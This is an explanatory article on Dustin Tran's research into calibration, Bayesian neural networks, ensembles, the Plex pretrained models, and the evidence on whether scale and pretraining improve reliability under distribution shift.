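# Dustin Tran's view that scale and pretraining improve model reliability

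## From Bayesian neural networks to the question of scale

Dustin Tran is a machine learning researcher who has argued, alone and with colleagues at Google, that larger neural networks trained on broader data tend to be more reliable. On this view, researchers should judge a special method for handling uncertainty by whether it works better than a bigger model that uses the same amount of computation.

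Tran built Bayesian tools before he took up the question of scale. He completed his PhD at Columbia University under David Blei and Andrew Gelman in 2020 and worked as a research scientist at Google Brain, according to The Thesis Review, a podcast that interviewed him about his thesis. According to a saved copy of his homepage from February 2026, he then worked at Google DeepMind on post-training (further training that turns a language model into an assistant, for example on human preferences) for the Gemini models up to Gemini 2.5, and later led the post-training team at xAI. He has since moved to Elorian, according to *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning.

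Tran worked on both Bayesian methods and scale for years before he contrasted the two. In 2018, while still publishing on probabilistic programming, he also co-authored Mesh-TensorFlow, software for splitting one very large network across many processors.

### Calibration and distribution shift

In their NeurIPS 2020 tutorial, *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan said that users should be able to tell from a network's confidence when to trust it, and that its performance should hold up when the data change.

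The first demand is mostly a matter of calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Take all the days on which a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain. If it rained on 80% of them, the forecaster is calibrated. If it rained on fewer, the forecaster is overconfident, and if on more, underconfident. To get a single number, researchers sort a model's N predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

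ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over all bins b

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose a model gives only 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 800 are right. The gap is |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10, which is also the model's ECE. If it then gives 1,000 more answers at 60% confidence and 600 are right, the ECE falls to 0.05 because half the predictions are now in a bin with no gap, even though the first 1,000 answers are just as overconfident as before.

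A useless model can also have a low ECE. Tran and his co-presenters gave the example of ten cases, three of them positive. A model that assigns every case a 30% chance of being positive has an ECE of zero, but it cannot distinguish one case from another. A model that assigns the three positives a 90% chance and the seven negatives a 10% chance classifies every case correctly, but its ECE is 0.10 because its confidence is only 90%.

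For this reason the presenters also recommended proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The base-rate model scores 0.21 and the informative one 0.01, so the informative model correctly ranks higher.

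Good probabilities matter because people act on them. One of the tutorial's medical examples treats calling a diseased eye healthy as ten times as bad as calling a healthy eye diseased. A clinic using that weighting should flag any eye whose chance of disease exceeds one in eleven, about 9%. If a model gives a 2% chance when the true figure is 15%, the clinic will send home patients it should have flagged, even though "healthy" is the most likely label at either figure. A hospital can also set a confidence threshold and pass every case below it to a doctor, but this works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

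The second demand concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The inputs may change while their relation to the labels stays fixed, as when a driving system trained on daylight footage is used at night. Classes may also become more or less common, or a class may appear that was absent from the training data. Test data from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution.

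Distribution shift damages both accuracy and calibration. The presenters showed results from Ovadia and colleagues (2019) on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs corrupted with increasing severity. As the corruption grew, the networks made more mistakes, and their confidence did not fall enough to match. Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct confidence on familiar data. It divides a network's raw output scores by one number chosen on held-out examples. Tran and colleagues added a caveat about using it under shift. A number that corrects confidence on one distribution will not necessarily correct it on another.

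### One network or many

Ordinary training produces a single setting of a network's weights, and so a single prediction for each input. That prediction can express noise in the data, such as disagreement among the people who labelled a blurry image, but it leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and which more data could reduce. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but disagree on other inputs, and a user who sees predictions from only one setting can't see that disagreement.

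A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The researcher begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w before any data, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior given the training data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prediction for a new input x then averages over every setting, each weighted by its posterior probability:

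p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Where the plausible settings agree, the average is confident. Where they disagree, typically far from the training data, it spreads out.

The obstacle is p(D), itself an integral over all possible settings of what may be millions of weights. Tran (2020), in *Probabilistic Programming for Deep Learning*, his thesis, called computing the posterior "the central computational challenge in probabilistic inference". His usual answer was variational inference, which replaces the integral with an optimization. The researcher picks a family of simple distributions q(w; λ) and adjusts the parameters λ until q lies as close as possible to the posterior. Since nobody can measure the distance to an unknown posterior directly, the algorithm maximizes a stand-in, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

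ELBO(λ) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w; λ) ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weights that explain the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges q for straying from the prior.

A deep ensemble is a cruder way to combine predictions from several models. The researcher trains several networks separately, from different random starts, and averages their predictions, without using a prior or posterior. The three presenters reported that deep ensembles were consistently among the best-performing methods, especially under shift. They also distinguished ensembles from Bayesian methods, although one is commonly treated as a special case of the other. A Bayesian method weights an infinite collection of functions by prior and posterior, while an ensemble weights a handful of networks equally. The drawback of ensembles is that ten networks need ten times as much compute and storage as one.

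### What the Bayesian tools were for

*Edward* (Tran, Kucukelbir and colleagues, 2016) describes a software library meant to make models of this kind easy to write and fast to fit. The library is named after the statistician George Edward Pelham Box and organized around his working cycle: build a model, infer its hidden quantities from data, criticize the fit, and revise. The paper's opening example is a small Bayesian neural network. Tran and colleagues generated 50 noisy points along a cosine curve, put a normal prior on every weight and bias of a two-layer network, and ran 1,000 steps of variational inference. When they drew several networks from the fitted distribution and plotted them against the points, the curves followed the cosine across the range the data covered.

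In a probabilistic programming language, the user writes a statistical model as a program and the software supplies the inference. Speed was the harder promise, since older languages tended either to accept almost any model and run slowly, or to run fast on a narrow class. In *Deep Probabilistic Programming*, Tran, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) sought both generality and speed by building Edward into TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library. They also let the user take inference methods apart and recombine them, like the layers of a network. On a logistic regression benchmark, Edward ran at least 35 times faster than Stan and 6 times faster than PyMC3, two established systems, and it matched hand-written TensorFlow code. Edward used a graphics processor in that test, so the figures reflect hardware support as well as language design. That support was much of the point, since in the thesis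 Tran gave "unprecedented scales to billions of parameters" as one of the aims of the whole enterprise.

Bayesian Layers, from 2019, applied the idea to individual layers, the parts from which practitioners assemble networks. Tran and Nado explained the design in a 2021 summer-school talk, *Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines*. A network is a composition of layers, and a random variable can enter at any of them, in the weights or hidden units, in the function a layer computes, or in the output. A researcher could make a standard architecture Bayesian layer by layer. Tran and Nado demonstrated this with an LSTM, a network for sequences, and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

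Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues introduced rank-1 Bayesian neural networks in 2020 to make Bayesian neural networks more efficient, since a distribution over every weight is computationally demanding and hard to train. They started with BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share one weight matrix and differ only by small multiplicative vectors, and placed priors on those vectors alone. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the distribution then covers 2,000 numbers per member instead of the million in a full Bayesian treatment. They approximated the posterior with a mixture of several components, so the network could represent several distinct solutions and the variation around each.

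### "What about scale?"

That mixture was a response to a known failure of variational networks. A network's loss surface has many separate valleys, or modes, each holding a different good solution. The 2020 tutorial has a slide headed "What happened to Bayesian neural nets?", which cites work by Fort and colleagues (2019) on this surface. Variational networks average well within one mode but fail to explore the rest. A deep ensemble is simpler and less principled, but its members start from different places, so they land in several modes and capture disagreements that variational networks miss.

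Tran and colleagues also objected that Bayes' rule makes sense when the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of the weights describes how the data arose, but that nobody can confirm this for many deep networks. If every setting is somewhat wrong, the posterior still narrows onto the least wrong one as data accumulate, even where a blend of several would predict better. They added that many recent papers had quietly altered Bayes' rule, by sharpening the posterior or giving the prior less weight, which left it "unclear what the model actually is".

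The presenters also criticised the default prior, an independent standard normal distribution on each weight, which most researchers used because it was convenient. This prior ignores the network's structure, offers no obvious way to specify behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and often constrains the weights so strongly that training suffers. The presenters suggested priors over functions as a more promising approach, because people usually have better intuitions about how outputs should respond to inputs than about individual weights. They were still working on the problem themselves, and their slides listed rank-1 networks among the recent advances. Other researchers have since defended Bayesian deep learning more fully.

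The tutorial's section on recent work opened with a slide that read "What about scale?", followed by a chart plotting the quality of uncertainty and robustness against the number of parameters, from 100,000 to 10 trillion. The uncertainty-robustness frontier is the curve of the best results obtainable at each size. A new method counts as progress if it raises this curve, not if it only moves right along it, which anyone can do by training a bigger network.

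The presenters named two ways to lift it. One is marginalization, their word for averaging the predictions of several networks. The other is to build in better assumptions, either as Bayesian priors or as inductive biases, which are preferences that come from the architecture or the training data. One example is data augmentation, in which the researcher adds altered copies of the training images so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Another is SNGP, a method that replaces the output layer with one designed to grow less certain as inputs move away from the training data.

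Their account of ensembles contains an early form of the later argument. They described an ensemble as a single giant model. Ten networks side by side amount to one network ten times the size, with no connections between its ten parts. On this view, an ensemble's gains over a single member are unsurprising, and the open question is whether a network of the same total size, with its parts connected, would have done better.

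The tutorial had no section on pretraining (training a model on a large, broad dataset before adapting it to a particular task), but its closing list of open problems came close to the topic. Tran and colleagues asked, "What is the role of priors on increasingly larger and diverse datasets?" A prior matters most when data are scarce, so the question poses some challenge to methods that depend on choosing a good one.

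### Ten small networks against one large one

In *Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B*, presented at an ICML workshop in July 2021, Tran used the chart to criticize his own field. He wrote in the abstract that many papers fix an architecture, add a method, and report an improvement over the original network, regardless of how much extra computation the method uses. He argued that when the comparison adjusts for scale, for example by comparing an ensemble of ten with a model scaled up ten times, the improvements "significantly diminish or vanish altogether".

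The reasoning is the same as in any controlled experiment. Suppose a network of 100 million parameters has an ECE of 0.08, and an ensemble of ten such networks has an ECE of 0.05. The usual paper would report a gain of 0.03 from ensembling. But the ensemble both averages several networks and uses ten times the computation. If a single network of a billion parameters also reaches 0.05, the whole gain was available without averaging. If it reaches only 0.06 or 0.07, ensembling adds a further gain of 0.01 or 0.02, and the ensemble was a good use of the computation. These numbers are invented, but they show that the equal-compute test can come out either way. A method that passes the test has stronger evidence behind it than one compared only with a smaller baseline.

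The chart in the 2020 tutorial measured size in parameters, whereas the frontier sought in the 2021 abstract is "as a function of compute". The difference matters for BatchEnsemble, whose members share nearly all their weights. Four members need hardly more parameters than one, so the tutorial's presenters could call it consistently the best method for a given parameter count. But BatchEnsemble also copies every example once per member, so four members need roughly four times the computation on each input.

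An ensemble and a single larger network can need different hardware even when they use the same total compute. Ten ensemble members can train on ten separate machines, each holding one small network in memory, while one large network needs hardware that can hold all of it. A team with a small dataset may gain little from ten times the parameters. Someone who has to run a fixed model on a phone cannot choose the larger network, and can hardly run the ensemble either. These points complicate the comparison, but a paper should still make it, because reporting only the original network as a baseline leaves all of these questions open.

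The claim that gains "diminish or vanish" is a generalization about a literature, and the abstract gives no figures for it. Tran said he would support it with several joint projects, which he also credited with advancing the frontier through "efficient ensembles alongside priors and inductive biases". So he criticized the field for ignoring scale but still held that averaging and good priors help once scale is accounted for. He objected to comparing full ensembles with a baseline that had a tenth of the resources.

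Fair comparisons also need common code, because small differences in set-up can outweigh the effect of a method. The tutorial had introduced Uncertainty Baselines for this purpose, an open collection that then held 14 methods across 7 settings. When Tran and Nado presented the collection at the 2021 summer school, they showed the frontier again and drew two conclusions from recent work. Ensembles improve uncertainty and robustness at every point along the frontier, and large models have the best results in calibration and in detecting out-of-distribution data. Together, these conclusions suggest adding ensembles that need little extra compute to the largest models available. Tran and 25 co-authors tried this the following year in a project called Plex.

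## Plex: large pretrained models with small additions

Plex, short for "pretrained large model extensions", consists of two families of models, one for images and one for text. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *PLEX*, along with a definition of reliability and a large set of tests for it. They define a reliable model as one that represents its own uncertainty, generalizes robustly to new conditions and adapts efficiently to new data. They required a model to do all three at once, without customization for each task, because earlier work had split into narrow specialties. Methods for spotting unfamiliar classes, for example, often did this well but did worse on other tasks.

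### One output for ten kinds of test

The team tested uncertainty with four types of task:

- calibration
- selective prediction, in which the model passes its least certain cases to a person
- open set recognition, which means detecting inputs that belong to none of the training classes
- label uncertainty, which compares the model's probabilities with the spread of answers that human labellers gave

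Three more types covered robust generalization: ordinary test data, inputs whose appearance has changed, and subgroups that were rare or absent in training. The last three covered adaptation: learning from a few examples per class, the quality of uncertainty after such learning, and active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The ten types used 40 datasets, 14 for finetuning (further training on data for a particular task) and 26 for evaluation on shifted data.

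Tran and colleagues finetuned Plex on each dataset but ruled out a separate score or separate tuning for each type of task. Nearly every test used the same output, the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. Suppose a classifier of dog breeds receives a photo of a coyote and assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three breeds. For calibration, its confidence is 40%. For open set recognition, its uncertainty score is one minus the highest probability, or 60%. Active learning uses the gap between the top two probabilities, and a gap of 5 points marks the photo as worth labelling.

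In *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) noted that the best earlier model for each task was usually specialized for it, and reported that Plex set new records on many of the 40 datasets. Its all-purpose uncertainty score still did worse than a specialized score on one hard test, telling unfamiliar CIFAR-10 photos from familiar CIFAR-100 ones. The all-purpose score ranked a random unfamiliar photo as more uncertain than a random familiar one 95.4% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the specialized score, which measures distance from the training data inside the network.

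The three image models build on the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They have 22 million, 87 million and 325 million parameters. The three text models build on T5, an earlier Google language model, and have 77 million, 250 million and 880 million parameters.

These models were small even in 2022. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues had already trained an image model with two billion parameters (*Scaling Vision Transformers*, 2021). The largest dense language model of the time had 540 billion (Dehghani, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, 2023), about 600 times as many as the largest Plex model. All six Plex models are tiny by 2026 standards, so Plex's scaling results cover only the bottom of the range of model sizes now in use.

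### BatchEnsemble

The first addition is BatchEnsemble. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, wrote the weights of member k as

W_k = W ∘ (r_k s_kᵀ)

Here W is the shared weight matrix, r_k is a vector with one number per input to the layer, s_k is a vector with one number per output, and ∘ means multiplying matching entries. The weight from input i to output j is therefore W_ij multiplied by the ith entry of r_k and the jth entry of s_k. The software doesn't have to build W_k, because scaling the inputs by r_k, applying W, and scaling the outputs by s_k gives the same result.

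The memory saving is large. A 1,024 × 4,096 matrix, the size used in the feedforward layers of the largest Plex image model, has 4.19 million weights. Each ensemble member adds 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120 numbers, or about 0.12%. Four members add about 0.5%, while an ensemble of four separate networks needs three extra copies of the whole matrix.

The saving in computation is smaller, because each example still goes through these layers once per member. Wen and colleagues pointed out that hardware with spare parallel capacity can process the copies together, and reported that a BatchEnsemble of four members ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble of four. Plex limits the extra computation by using BatchEnsemble only in the last two blocks of the network. With four members, a 24-block model would compute 22 + (2 × 4) = 30 blocks per example, a quarter more than a single model, while four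 separate networks would compute 96.

Ensemble members that share almost all their parameters may not disagree enough to be useful. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. A single network had an ECE of 0.034, BatchEnsemble 0.032 and a deep ensemble 0.007. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members made almost identical predictions, even on unfamiliar inputs.

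Wen and colleagues got better results than Zamyatin and colleagues, who attributed most of the difference to Wen and colleagues' larger networks and longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues also did not test transformers. Their findings therefore do not contradict Plex's, but they leave open why BatchEnsemble helped in Plex. It may have changed how the shared weights trained, and averaging different predictions may have added little.

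### Two replacements for the last layer

The other additions are last-layer methods, which replace only the network's final layer. With an ordinary final layer, confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between classes. An input unlike anything in the training data can be far from that boundary and so receive a very confident prediction.

Tran co-authored *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a weather chatbot whose users may ask about anything. The paper shows that the best worst-case strategy is to trust the model on familiar inputs and spread probability evenly over the classes on unfamiliar ones. If a ten-class model assigns 90% probability to its answer, but the input has an even chance of being familiar, that probability should drop to 50% (0.5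 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%). To apply this rule, the model needs to measure how far an input is from its training data.

A Gaussian process supplies one. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which inputs close together have similar outputs. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of two inputs from the features h and h′ that the network computes for them:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

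With a single noise-free training point, the variance of the output at a new point is 1 − k². It is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and more than 0.99 at a distance of 3. Uncertainty grows with distance from the data, whichever side of the class boundary the input is on. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), an extended account of the method, recommends using both distance from the training data and distance from the class boundary, since an input can be close to the data and also close to the boundary.

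An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training examples, which is impractical for datasets as large as ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photos. To approximate it, Liu and colleagues passed the network's features through a fixed set of random cosine functions, placed a normal prior on the weights that follow, and approximated the posterior over those weights. Plex's text models therefore keep a prior and posterior for only the last layer, and the rest of the network is ordinary.

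The original method, SNGP, also constrained the hidden layers so that distances between features would reflect meaningful differences between inputs. Tran and colleagues dropped this constraint from Plex because pretraining had already given the features that property.

The heteroscedastic last layer models label noise that varies from input to input. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) gives the example of ImageNet's dog breeds, which human labellers often confuse. This noise is in the data, so it differs from the epistemic uncertainty that a Gaussian process measures.

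Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, modelled label noise by adding a multivariate normal random variable to the network's class scores, with a covariance that depends on the image. For a photo of a husky, the model can learn that the scores for "husky" and "malamute" are noisy and how their noise is related, while the score for "teapot" has almost no noise. The model averages its class probabilities over many random draws. Collier and colleagues reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to 79.3%.

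Plex's image models use BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and finetuning, and add the heteroscedastic layer only in finetuning. Its text models start from T5's published weights because the team lacked the compute to pretrain T5 again. They add both BatchEnsemble and the Gaussian process layer in finetuning.

Tran and colleagues used ImageNet to compare adding the methods in both pretraining and finetuning with adding them only in finetuning. BatchEnsemble did better on all three measures when used in both phases, so the text models may not show it at its best. For the last-layer methods, finetuning alone was about as good, which is convenient because finetuning discards the pretrained last layer anyway.

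### The evidence for scale

To compare models overall, Tran and colleagues put every metric on a scale from 0 to 100 and took an unweighted average, over 139 metrics for vision and 54 for language. In both domains, the average rose from the small model to the medium to the large. The score depends on which metrics the team chose. For instance, accuracy and the Brier score count separately even when they measure the same predictions on the same dataset.

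More pretraining data also helped. The team pretrained image models on two versions of JFT, Google's internal collection of labelled web images, and measured their accuracy on ImageNet using ten labelled examples per class. After 4 million training steps, the model trained on 4 billion images reached 74.6%, against 73.0% for the one trained on 300 million. The model trained on 300 million images was still at 73.0% after 8 million steps, so longer training did not make up for the smaller dataset. The gain was only 1.6 points for about 13 times as many images, and the experiment measured only accuracy.

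In active learning without pretraining, choosing images to label by the model's uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random. After pretraining on JFT, choosing by uncertainty matched the best accuracy of random choice with 36% fewer labels on ImageNet and 10% fewer on Places365, a dataset of scene images. Both sets of models had the Plex additions, so the difference came from pretraining.

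Plex also tested Tran's equal-compute argument. Each step up in size takes about four times as much computation, so the fair comparison is between a larger model and an ensemble of four smaller ones. At the sizes tested, the larger single models tended to do better. Ensembling still improved the results at each size. In one comparison in the appendix, an ensemble of four standard image models scored 88.5 overall, against 86.0 for a single model.

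### Is fitting the data enough?

Tran and colleagues then asked whether they could predict a model's reliability from pretraining alone. Across their image models, those with lower training loss on JFT had higher overall reliability scores, with a correlation of −0.977. The correlation was weaker for the uncertainty part of the score, at −0.762. A straight-line fit to JFT loss therefore accounts for about 95% of the variation in the overall score and 58% of the variation in the uncertainty part. Training loss on the finetuning datasets predicted the overall score much less well, with correlations of about −0.5 to −0.6.

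The Plex paper concludes from this correlation that "simply fitting the data", with a large model trained well enough to use its capacity, is one of the most essential ingredients of reliability. The correlation alone cannot establish that. The models came from one laboratory and shared an architecture and much of their training. Larger models had lower loss and higher scores, but size could have produced both. If the models fall into three clusters by size, even a rough trend will look close to a straight line.

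A better test would hold size fixed, change how well a model fits its pretraining data, and check whether reliability changes too. Two results in the paper's appendices come close to this test, and neither matches the simple account that a better fit makes a model more reliable. In one, adding the heteroscedastic layer during pretraining improved performance on JFT, but after finetuning those models did no better than models with ordinary pretraining and the same final layer.

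The other result concerns sparse mixtures of experts, networks that send each image patch through only a few of their many subnetworks. Earlier work had found that they predict better than standard image models in pretraining. On Plex's tests, they scored higher than a standard model overall (86.8 against 86.0) but lower on uncertainty (92.0 against 92.7). Fitting the pretraining data may well be necessary for reliability, but these cases suggest that how a model fits the data also matters, especially for uncertainty.

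### The evidence for the additions

Tran and colleagues ranked versions of the large image model and of the medium and large text models that had different additions. The full combination had the best average rank in both domains. It used BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic layer for images and with the Gaussian process layer for text. The image version was nearly as reliable overall as a deep ensemble and needed much less compute.

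Average ranks do not show how large the gains were, and the detailed language results vary a good deal. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, nearly all the improvement came from scale. The plain model's score for ordinary predictions rose from 0.924 at the smallest size to 0.963 at the largest. The additions raised the largest model's score only to 0.965 and lowered the smallest model's to 0.913.

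The pattern reversed on another test. The team built a dataset of requests to chatbots and held some out as unsupported, including requests in a familiar area, such as banking, for a service the chatbot does not offer. The plain model became slightly worse at detecting unsupported requests as it grew elevenfold, with its score falling from 0.710 to 0.692. With the additions, which change how the model represents uncertainty, the score rose from 0.689 to 0.781 over the same increase in size.

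Plex was not the best method on every task. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and averages the resulting predictions, was best at detecting toxic comments. It scored 0.906 at the largest model size, against 0.890 for Plex and 0.886 for the plain model. Plex is a good default across many tasks, as its designers intended, but another method may work better for a single task.

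### The test at 22 billion parameters

Dehghani and colleagues, including Tran, later trained an image model about 67 times as large as Plex's largest. They ran it on several of Plex's tests, with and without the Plex additions. The table shows accuracy and ECE on ImageNet photos with artificial corruptions such as blur, the ability to distinguish ImageNet photos from unfamiliar scenes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and the error in matching the spread of human labels.

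| Model | Accuracy, corrupted photos | ECE, corrupted photos | Detecting unfamiliar scenes | Label-uncertainty error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 325 million | 70.1% | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Plex, 325 million | 71.3% | 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Plain, 22 billion | 83.7% | 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| 22 billion with BatchEnsemble | 81.0% | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 22 billion with BatchEnsemble and heteroscedastic layer | 80.9% | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

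The plain 22-billion-parameter model beat the much smaller Plex model on everything except label uncertainty, where it was the worst of the five. It also had a better combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet photos than earlier models, both before and after temperature scaling. Besides being larger, the new model divided each image into smaller patches and so used more computation per image.

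On corrupted photos, the additions closed about three quarters of the gap in ECE between the plain small model and the plain giant, but less than a tenth of the gap in accuracy. A team that mainly needs well-calibrated confidence figures could therefore get much of the benefit from a small model with the additions, but that model would not be enough for a team that needs the giant's accuracy.

At 22 billion parameters, the additions improved how the model handled label uncertainty but made everything else in the table worse. ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17 or 0.18. Dehghani and colleagues called this surprising and suggested three causes. Pretraining was so expensive that they added BatchEnsemble only in finetuning, they may have searched too few training settings, and the additions may need their own techniques to keep training stable at this size.

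The first explanation agrees with Plex's finding that BatchEnsemble works better when present from pretraining onward. The team also had to use it throughout the network, whereas Plex used it only in the last two blocks. Both modified versions included these BatchEnsemble layers, so the experiment did not test the heteroscedastic layer alone, although that was the addition that had worked well in Plex when introduced only in finetuning.

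## Does pretraining help on data unlike the pretraining data?

The plain image model with 22 billion parameters beat much smaller ones on corrupted photos, but a blurred photo of a dog still resembles the web photos used in pretraining. Medical scans don't resemble those photos, and some distribution shifts cause errors without adding anything new to the images. Researchers disagree about how much scale and pretraining help in those cases.

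### Early support

Kaiming He and colleagues (2018) argued that pretraining on ImageNet mainly saves time, because a network trained from scratch for long enough reaches the same accuracy. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted this for accuracy but found large gains on other measures. They pretrained networks on ImageNet photos shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, finetuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, pretraining cut a variant of calibration error from 13.3% to 3.6%. It also raised the chance that a network would assign more uncertainty to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one, from 69.4% to 83.1%.

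Pretraining also helped when many of the training labels were wrong. It reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 28.7% to 15.9%, averaged over levels of label corruption from none to total. The gain did not depend on overlapping categories, since the error was still only 14.5% when the researchers removed 153 related classes from the pretraining data.

One of their results illustrates Tran's later complaint about weak baselines. A standard correction for wrong labels reduced the error of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 from 55.4% to 52.6% but raised the error of pretrained networks from 39.1% to 42.8%. A researcher who tested the correction only on networks trained from scratch would have recommended a method that makes pretrained networks worse.

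In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) used seven datasets to test thirteen models on text that differed in style, topic or vocabulary from their training text. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's performance fell by more than 35% on the unfamiliar text. RoBERTa, a large pretrained model, did slightly better on unfamiliar text than on familiar text.

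Model size did not explain the difference. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, two other pretrained models, had just as large a performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar text as the smaller versions. RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. But the amount of data cannot be the whole reason, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe, a set of word vectors used by some of the weaker models, was trained on about 840 billion.

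### Accuracy and effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too. Scale may therefore raise accuracy everywhere without making a model any less sensitive to the shift itself. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary test accuracy predicts:

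effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is a trend line fitted to standard models, which have no extra data and no special method for robustness.

Take an invented example. One standard model scores 70% on the ordinary test and 58% on shifted data, and another scores 80% and 70%. A straight line through them predicts 82% on shifted data for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy. If a large pretrained model scores 90% and 82%, it beats both standard models by a wide margin, but its effective robustness is zero. A different pretrained model scores 85% and 79%. The line predicts 76%, so its effective robustness is 3 points, although its shifted accuracy is lower than the large model's. The gap between the two tests also shrinks along the line, from 12 points to 8, so a smaller gap alone is not evidence of effective robustness. (In practice researchers rescale the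 accuracies before fitting the line, since no model can exceed 100%.)

The model that scores 82% is the better choice of the two for use on the shifted data. It would also get the higher reliability score in Plex, because that score counts accuracy on shifted data however a model achieves it. Effective robustness is instead useful for finding out whether pretraining helps with distribution shift beyond making models better in general.

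Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photos that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, a model's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on the new photos almost perfectly. Most methods designed for robustness gave no effective robustness, meaning accuracy above this trend, on natural shifts like this one. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. In the best case, a model trained on 300 million JFT images lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 that the trend predicted. Another model trained on the same images scored 0.23 points below the trend.

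The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where extra data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. Whether pretraining helps therefore depends on the kind of shift. Taori and colleagues also found that effective robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so the 22-billion-parameter model's good results on corrupted photos are weak evidence about natural shifts.

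Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the test to more than 3,000 models and to data such as satellite images and wildlife photos. They compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. On both ImageNetV2 and the satellite images, a straight line accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data, after rescaling. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

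Pretraining on ImageNet raised both accuracies in all three cases that Miller and colleagues examined most closely. The finetuned models stayed on the line for satellite images and for a reproduction of CIFAR-10, but followed a different line for photos from automatic wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues conjectured that pretraining helps when a camera in a new place has an unfamiliar view because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, and that this variety would help less with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

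The linear trend between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted data has exceptions. Models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower accuracy on shifted data.

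Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten language models and found the pretrained ones less robust to noisy data than older types of model. This is the opposite of the 2019 result for images with wrong labels, so neither result necessarily holds for both kinds of data.

### What the pretraining data contain

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with text from the web, lost about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of this smaller drop: the number of training images, where they came from, the use of language in training, the use of language prompts in testing, and the training objective.

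To test the role of language in training, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained one model on the photos with this text and another on the same photos with ordinary class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

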